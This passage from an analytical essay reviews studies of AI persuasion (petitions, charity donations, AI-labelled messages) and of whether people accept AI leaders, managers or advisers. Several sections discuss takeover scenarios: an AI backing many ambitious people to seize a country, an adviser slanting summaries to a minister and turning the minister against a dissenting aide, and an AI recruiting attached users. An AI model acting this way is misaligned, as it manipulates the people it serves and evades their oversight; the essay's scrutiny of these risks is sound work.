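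Models equalled human writers in 2024 and beat world champions in 2026, but how much of the difference comes from better models is unknown. The earlier study used single messages in the United States, the later one used conversations in Britain, and the human opponents differed. The value of conversation may also vary with the set-up, since *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

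### From opinions to actions

The last of the 2026 experiments measured donations, which show whether people act on a cause as well as agree with it. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. Claude persuaded a few more people to give than the canvassers did, but most of its lead came from larger gifts.

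Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Their two experiments included 14,779 British adults. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Across models and prompts, the correlation between opinion change and signatures produced was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Telling a model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment (16.2 points). A prompt that combined all the strategies produced the most (23.7). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the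 extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

If this holds generally, we could infer little about whether larger models can get people to act from the finding that they change more opinions. But the evidence is too weak to conclude that changing opinions and getting people to act are unrelated. The strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signatures, and any correlation is hard to detect across such a narrow range.

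### Facts, speed and patience

The 2026 preprint attributes the AI's lead over experts to how much information it supplied. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

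Claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, and listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Accuracy can suffer as a result. In the *Science* experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate, but the share for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. GPT-4.5 made a larger share of false claims than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

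False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded no better. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in nine minutes probably runs out of accurate ones.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6 (original arithmetic). The AI that had to write at human length and speed made about 12 but only tied with them. The debaters did better per claim, perhaps because of which points they chose to make or because of something the fact-checkers didn't count.

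The effects of speed and volume are hard to separate because the researchers restricted the AI's reply speed and reply length at the same time. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, while the unrestricted AI took less than one second. The experiments give little evidence that AI wins through patience. The restricted AI kept people talking for as many turns as the unrestricted one, and the human persuaders showed no sign of tiring over several conversations in a row, though patience would matter more to someone trying to hold a thousand.

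Whether the AI's advantage reflects intelligence, as the leadership studies measured it, depends on which part of the advantage we look at. The managers' Wonderlic test is timed, so it rewards solving problems quickly, but a manager who types five times faster than a colleague doesn't get a higher score for it. The test also gives no credit for wrong answers, whereas false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Limiting the AI's output removed its entire lead over coached debaters without making the underlying model less intelligent. That lead therefore seems to come more from how much text the AI can produce than from its intelligence.

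Even when limited to human length and speed, the AI moved opinions by about 9.7 points, twice as much as random members of the public did. Knowing the relevant facts about a policy and arguing clearly from them draws on abilities that intelligence tests partly measure in people. An AI would need some of these abilities to be as persuasive as a champion debater, even if it then needed only speed to be more persuasive.

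### Paid listeners and fading effects

People in all these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. Conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would choose to spend that long discussing planning law with a chatbot. The persuaders were strangers who could only type, so the results may not apply to a doctor, a friend or a politician speaking in person. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and prevented people from typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but probably slowed the human persuaders.

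Most of the change in opinion also fades. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after the later conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. When participants from the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

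The two follow-ups used different models and people, but together they suggest that most of the loss comes early. About a seventh of the effect remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have remained if it had lost 60% of its strength every month (original arithmetic). A small lasting change is also hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, which would presumably have ended with the conversation.

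Each conversation also had only one persuader, whereas in an election or a boardroom somebody usually argues the other side. If opposing effects added up, an AI that shifts listeners by 14 points would produce a net shift of about 4 against a coached debater who shifts them by 10, and two equally persuasive AIs would cancel out. The effects may not add up, though, since hearing both sides could make listeners more sceptical of each. Barak and Edelman have this situation in mind when they expect people to have AI tools of their own, but an experiment with one persuader per conversation can't show who would win.

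### Whether a modest advantage would be enough

A four-point advantage over a champion debater is modest, but a champion can hold only one conversation at a time. Talking to 50 million people for 14 minutes each would take one person nearly 12 million hours, or about 6,000 years of full-time work (original arithmetic). An AI company could run the conversations in parallel. If a campaign reached a tenth of voters this way and 2% of them switched sides, the margin between two parties would change by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close election.

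*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay from the time of GPT-3, argues that the time available for personal conversation has always limited persuasion. Its author expects a companion or assistant that people use every day to affect their views about as much as an opinionated spouse does. Such a system would need only enough trust to bring people back before the effect wore off, so the fading that researchers have measured is less reassuring. However, the quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' experiments became harder to persuade with repeated contact. Their persuader was often trying to mislead them, though, and an assistant that was right nearly every day might keep their trust.

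The essay gives reasons to doubt that strong manipulation is easy. People who were easily persuaded by untrustworthy strangers would have done badly during human evolution, so we should expect people to have some resistance to manipulation. Political loyalties are also stable. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite enormous spending on persuasion.

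*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum essay, goes further and argues that an AI slightly better than the best humans could take over a country. Lenin and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities. An AI could back many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. It could also start with the heads of AI companies, whose products reach almost a billion users and write code that runs nearly everywhere. The essay cites people who have developed delusions in long exchanges with chatbots as evidence that some adults are easy to influence.

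The examples from history are less helpful than they seem because thousands of persuasive people have wanted to rule a country, and we remember the few who succeeded. The essay's proposal is to back many candidates, since most fail and luck plays a part. But each candidate is another person who might reveal the plot, so backing more of them makes it harder to hide.

The essay reports an objection from the author's friend that societies adapt. The friend argued that people notice strange events and push back, unlike a computer with a security flaw, which stays vulnerable until someone repairs it, and that competition for any power worth having is already fierce. One commenter added that if AI made everyone more persuasive, many more people would compete and power might become more evenly spread. Another pointed out that the cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and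 power games as well as words.

Persuading someone on one issue also gives an AI far less than power over them. A person who now agrees that the government should build more houses has not agreed to obey the AI that made the case. Lasting control depends on getting many people to act, often against their own interests, and to keep doing so while others try to change their minds. Suppose a plan needs five officials to agree, and each has a 40% chance of saying yes to a skilled human and a 50% chance of saying yes to an AI. The human's plan would succeed 1% of the time and the AI's 3% (original arithmetic), so a small advantage with each official roughly triples the chance of success, but the plan still nearly always fails.

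That calculation supports the sceptics if a failed attempt alerts everyone, but it supports the essay's argument if the AI can quietly try again a hundred times. Persuasion experiments can't show which case is more realistic, because they measure the chance of agreement at a single step, with very little at stake.

People may also gain more from these abilities than the machines do. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could go to whoever can use the most persuasive systems, or to the companies that build them and can decide which positions they argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could instead spread power, by helping small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. If a party won an election with a chatbot's help, the party would hold the power, and the chatbot would gain something lasting only if it had aims of its own and the winners kept taking its advice.

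## Whether people accept direction from a machine

People follow leaders partly for reasons that have little to do with argument, such as feeling that the leader is one of them.

### Why groups follow typical members

Antonakis and colleagues draw on the social psychologist Michael Hogg when they say that a very intelligent leader may seem too cerebral to be typical of the group. In *A Social Identity Theory of Leadership*, Hogg (2001) argues that leadership grows out of the psychology of belonging. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the groups they belong to. Each group has a prototype, the attitudes and behaviour that members see as characteristic of it and that set it apart from other groups. Group prototypicality is how closely someone matches this prototype.

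People who identify strongly with a group shift their views towards its prototype. The most typical member shifts least, so the others appear to be following that person, who may not have tried to lead. Members also like typical colleagues more, and people comply more readily with someone they like. Over time, they attribute the typical member's influence to personality and start to see that person as charismatic.

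Hogg describes an experiment in which 184 students expected to join a small discussion group with a randomly appointed leader, whose opinions were either typical or untypical of the group. Students rated the typical leader as much more effective, but only when the researchers made group membership prominent. In a field study of 143 people on three-week outdoor courses, members also thought more highly of leaders who were typical and well liked, especially those members who identified strongly with their group.

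Steffens, Munt and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing the social identity theory of leadership*, pooled 128 results from 32,834 people and found a moderate-to-large effect of leaders' typicality of their group. The effect was stronger when researchers asked about the leader's closeness to the group's ideal member rather than its average member. It was weaker for leaders who acted in the group's interest, which suggests that serving a group can partly make up for not being typical of it.

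### What the theory predicts for a machine

Hogg reports two further experiments with 328 members of subgroups within a larger organisation. They supported a leader from their own subgroup more than one from the other, particularly if they identified strongly with their own. If people regard an AI system as an outsider, it should meet most resistance in groups with a strong identity, such as a regiment or a political party, and little in a pool of freelancers who have never met.

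People may see an AI system as an outsider in some situations but not in others, because a group's prototype depends on which other group its members have in mind. Employees who compare their firm with a competitor might think of the firm's AI system as "ours". If the firm announces that machines will replace half the staff, the same employees will probably compare people with machines, and no AI system can then belong to their group. Hogg adds that leaders can reshape a prototype to suit themselves, as Margaret Thatcher did during the Falklands War by promoting her own nationalistic picture of Britain. The owners of an AI system could try something similar. The finding about ideal members also suggests that an AI system, though it can't be an average accountant, might match accountants' ideal of someone accurate and impartial.

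A machine also differs from a clever colleague in that it doesn't compete for promotion. In Simonton's Model 3, group members who are more intelligent than the leader reduce the leader's influence by challenging it. If they had no wish to challenge a machine, the criticism term would disappear, leaving Model 2. A machine 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) above the group would then have an influence of 0.31 instead of 0.19. At three SDs, its influence would rise only from 0.020 to 0.021, because almost no members would be more intelligent than it (original arithmetic). Freedom from rivalry would therefore help a system slightly ahead of people much more than one far ahead of them. That freedom might also end if the machine became head of a department, since someone there probably wanted the job.

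### The same message from a different author

Researchers can test whether people resist a message because it comes from a machine by showing everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues did this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). In 2024 they had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected any factual errors. They told some of their 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and did not tell the rest who the author was.

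The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows the differences between labels, as reported in the version that Gallegos and colleagues published in 2026.

| Comparison | Difference in persuasive effect, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
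| AI label against human label, without participants who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study can't show that labels have no effect. Its sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about three points. The interval in the first row includes a loss of up to 2.89 points, or three-tenths of the average effect (original arithmetic). Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.1 points. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views and called the AI an expert, so a plain "written by AI" label on a message about abortion might weaken its effect more.

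Other experiments have found that people respond less favorably to messages they believe came from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which readers found arguments significantly less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent, but were just as willing to use the advice. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health communication, reports that an AI label weakened messages correcting false health claims, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, especially among those who thought they were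 talking to a person.

These results suggest that people often think less of an AI source, but that this only partly reduces a message's effect. They are weaker evidence about leadership than about persuasion, because a reader gives up nothing by agreeing with an AI-written leaflet, while an employee who accepts a machine's decision about their pay may lose money.

### When people prefer an algorithm's judgement

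Research on advice comes closer to that situation, because people in these studies often choose whether a person or a machine should make a judgement that affects them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for the decision to take account of them as individuals.

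The results fit this rule. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 SD (95% interval 0.17 to 0.37). Where either failed, they favoured humans by 0.50 SD (0.37 to 0.63). If ratings follow a normal curve, a preference of 0.50 SD means that about 69% of ratings of the human are higher than the average rating of the AI (original arithmetic). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives stock-market forecasts as an example of where people readily turn to AI. Patients often want a human doctor to check them for skin cancer even when an AI system is more accurate, because they feel that a doctor will take their particular circumstances into account.

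Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed 440 results from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. They found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 SD. They say that consumers' resistance is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it, so an average over 20 years may be a poor guide to how people treat current systems.

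Managers make both kinds of decision. Staff might accept a delivery schedule from a machine because it can compare thousands of routes. They are less likely to accept its choice of whom to promote, since most people think their own case needs individual attention. A more intelligent machine could meet the first condition of the 2025 meta-analysis by being visibly more capable. It would meet the second only if people came to believe that it understood them as individuals, or stopped caring whether it did. Long conversations with a chatbot might produce that belief, but most of the older algorithms in this research couldn't hold a conversation.

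The meta-analysis also found that people showed a stronger preference for AI in what they said than in what they did. Surveys may therefore overstate how willing people are to follow a machine, even on tasks where they think it is better.

### Human and AI managers

Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 American adults into teams of three, each with a supposed human or AI manager presented as male, female or of no stated gender. Team members had four minutes to discuss which of five cartoon suspects was a robber, and the manager then named the best player, who received an extra £0.50. There was actually no manager, and a computer picked the winner at random. Everyone rated the manager's trustworthiness, competence and fairness from 0 to 10, and said how willing they would be to work with a similar manager again.

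Before the task, participants rated human managers somewhat higher than AI managers, though both averaged around 7. Afterwards, winners rated their managers higher, whether human or AI, while losers generally rated them lower. Losers' ratings fell most for AI managers presented as female, and male managers, both human and AI, tended to get better ratings. People apparently applied some of their prejudices about human bosses to AI managers shown with cartoon faces.

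The detailed comparisons rest on few people. Each of the six kinds of manager had about 93 participants, a third of whom won the bonus. Cui and Yasseri split those winners into men and women, which leaves about 15 people in each group (original arithmetic). The findings on gender therefore need to be tested in a larger study.

Women who thought they had contributed more than their teammates, but did not win, marked human managers down more than AI managers. Cui and Yasseri suggest that women may expect more of human leaders. Alternatively, losing out may hurt less when a machine makes the decision, because a snub from a person reflects on one's standing with other people. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

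The study also did not test whether people do what an AI manager tells them. The manager gave no instructions, and its only decision in the 12-minute study was about 50 pence. A better test would run for several weeks with real wages at stake, and would have an AI system assign work, settle a disagreement and ask someone to redo a task. Researchers could record how often people complied, as well as what they thought of the manager.

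### People who lead machines

The one direct test of transfer between human groups and AI groups used only human leaders. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether someone who leads AI agents well also leads people well. Each of 249 people led six groups of three human followers and six groups of three agents built on GPT-4o. About half led the humans first.

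The groups solved puzzles in which no member had enough information alone. In one, they had to identify a rare fish from five candidates. Each member received some clues that everyone shared and others that only they could see. Some clues, such as a report that the fish had no yellow spots, ruled out a candidate, while others were irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them, put the clues together and state how likely each candidate was.

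Replacing an average leader with one who was a standard deviation (SD) better raised a group's score by about 0.65 SD. Leaders one SD above the average solved 53% of the problems, and those one SD below solved 10%.

Leaders' scores with AI followers correlated at 0.67 with their scores with human followers. Six puzzles measure a person's skill imperfectly, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Correcting for this error raised the correlation to 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.88. Some of the correlation reflected abilities such as typing fast and solving puzzles without a team. Controlling for these left a corrected correlation of 0.69.

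The same habits tended to accompany success in both settings. The table shows how strongly each correlated with a leader's contribution after adjusting for skill at the task.

| Leader's communication | With human followers | With AI followers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Number of questions | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Turns in the conversation | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Use of words like "we" and "us" | 0.17 | 0.16 |
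| Positive emotion | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Leaders' use of "we" was linked to success almost as strongly with AI followers as with human ones. Hogg's theory would suggest that the word helps by giving people a shared identity, but that doesn't readily explain the link when the followers are software. Leaders who say "we" may succeed because of other useful things they do, or GPT-4o may respond to the word as the people whose writing it learned from would. Positive emotion mattered more with human followers. Some leaders commented that strong human followers were better to work with than AI ones because they filtered information and occasionally suggested ways to tackle the puzzles.

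The findings carried over between the two settings under favourable conditions. The same people led in both settings, the puzzles were equally difficult, the outcome was the group's score, and the leaders succeeded in similar ways. Claims about superintelligent leaders usually lack all of these advantages.

The study tested GPT-4o only as a follower of human leaders, so it doesn't show how people would respond to GPT-4o as their leader. Good human leaders got information from both human and AI followers, but people might not confide in an AI leader. Researchers could test this by reversing Weidmann and colleagues' design and having AI systems of different abilities question the same groups of people. That would still test only part of leadership, because followers in the puzzles had every reason to cooperate and the leader never had to ask them for anything they would rather not do.

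### Advisers who need no followers

An AI system can affect decisions without leading anyone, for example by advising a minister who then announces the policy in their own name. Civil servants follow the minister, whose authority and membership of the group are not in doubt, so the system doesn't have to seem like a typical member of the group. Patel's point that power depends on authority and trust still applies, but the system needs only the minister's trust, because the minister already has the authority.

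Two people concerned about AI risk discussed online how far such an adviser could steer the minister. One expected AI advisers to resemble human technical experts, who have real influence but are not extraordinarily persuasive. Experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or let their politics affect their advice, and politicians sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little, but democracies have survived this. This participant also thought that developers would control what AI systems say about the most sensitive questions, such as whether the systems are safe.

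The other replied that an AI system would do more than an expert, because it would combine the roles of trusted adviser and personal assistant. It would gain trust by being visibly right across many subjects, and it would summarise the documents and conversations that its user had no time to read. A human expert finds it hard to influence many decision-makers at once, and they still mostly work out for themselves whether to believe the expert and who disagrees. An AI system could do much of that thinking for all of them. It might, for example, gradually persuade a minister to distrust the one human adviser who kept raising objections.

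Spot checks offer some protection against this. Suppose an adviser writes 100 summaries a year and slants ten of them. A minister who compares five random summaries with the original documents each year has a 42% chance of checking at least one slanted summary in the first year, and an 80% chance within three years (original arithmetic). But this helps only if the minister can see that the summary is slanted. The protection weakens as the subject becomes harder to understand, unless the minister has other advisers who can follow it and have no reason to hide the problem.

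The two participants disagreed less than they first appeared to. The sceptic had been thinking of somewhat weaker systems and accepted that people would be tempted to defer to stronger ones on every question of strategy. But the sceptic objected to calling this persuasion, since people would be deferring because the system was competent. That distinction matters because in Simonton's formula for human leadership, leaders have less influence when followers can't understand them, but a person who defers to a competent adviser has stopped trying to follow the reasoning. A wider intelligence gap could then increase the adviser's influence, as long as the person could still see good results.

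Good results are easiest to see where feedback is quick. A minister can learn within months whether an AI system forecasts tax receipts well, but may leave office before learning whether its advice on pensions was sound. Accurate tax forecasts might lead the minister to trust the pensions advice too, though they are poor evidence that it is sound.

### Loyalty to a model

Some people become attached to an AI system without a comparable record by which to judge it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In 2023, users of the companion chatbot Replika were also distressed when its maker removed erotic role-play, and the company restored the feature for existing customers.

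GPT-5 was the more capable model, and Replika was much weaker than either. People's loyalty in these cases evidently did not depend on how intelligent the system was. They valued its familiar manner and the feeling that it knew them. This is close to what Hogg calls personal attraction, which comes from a relationship between individuals, unlike the liking that group members have for someone typical of the group. Individuals may therefore become devoted to a machine even if no group would accept it as a leader.

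The protesters wanted to keep using GPT-4o, which is very different from obeying it. Their success was also limited, since OpenAI decided when to restore the model and when to retire it. But they briefly changed a large company's plans, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o organised them. A system that asked its most attached users for help might achieve more, although asking would also warn everyone else.
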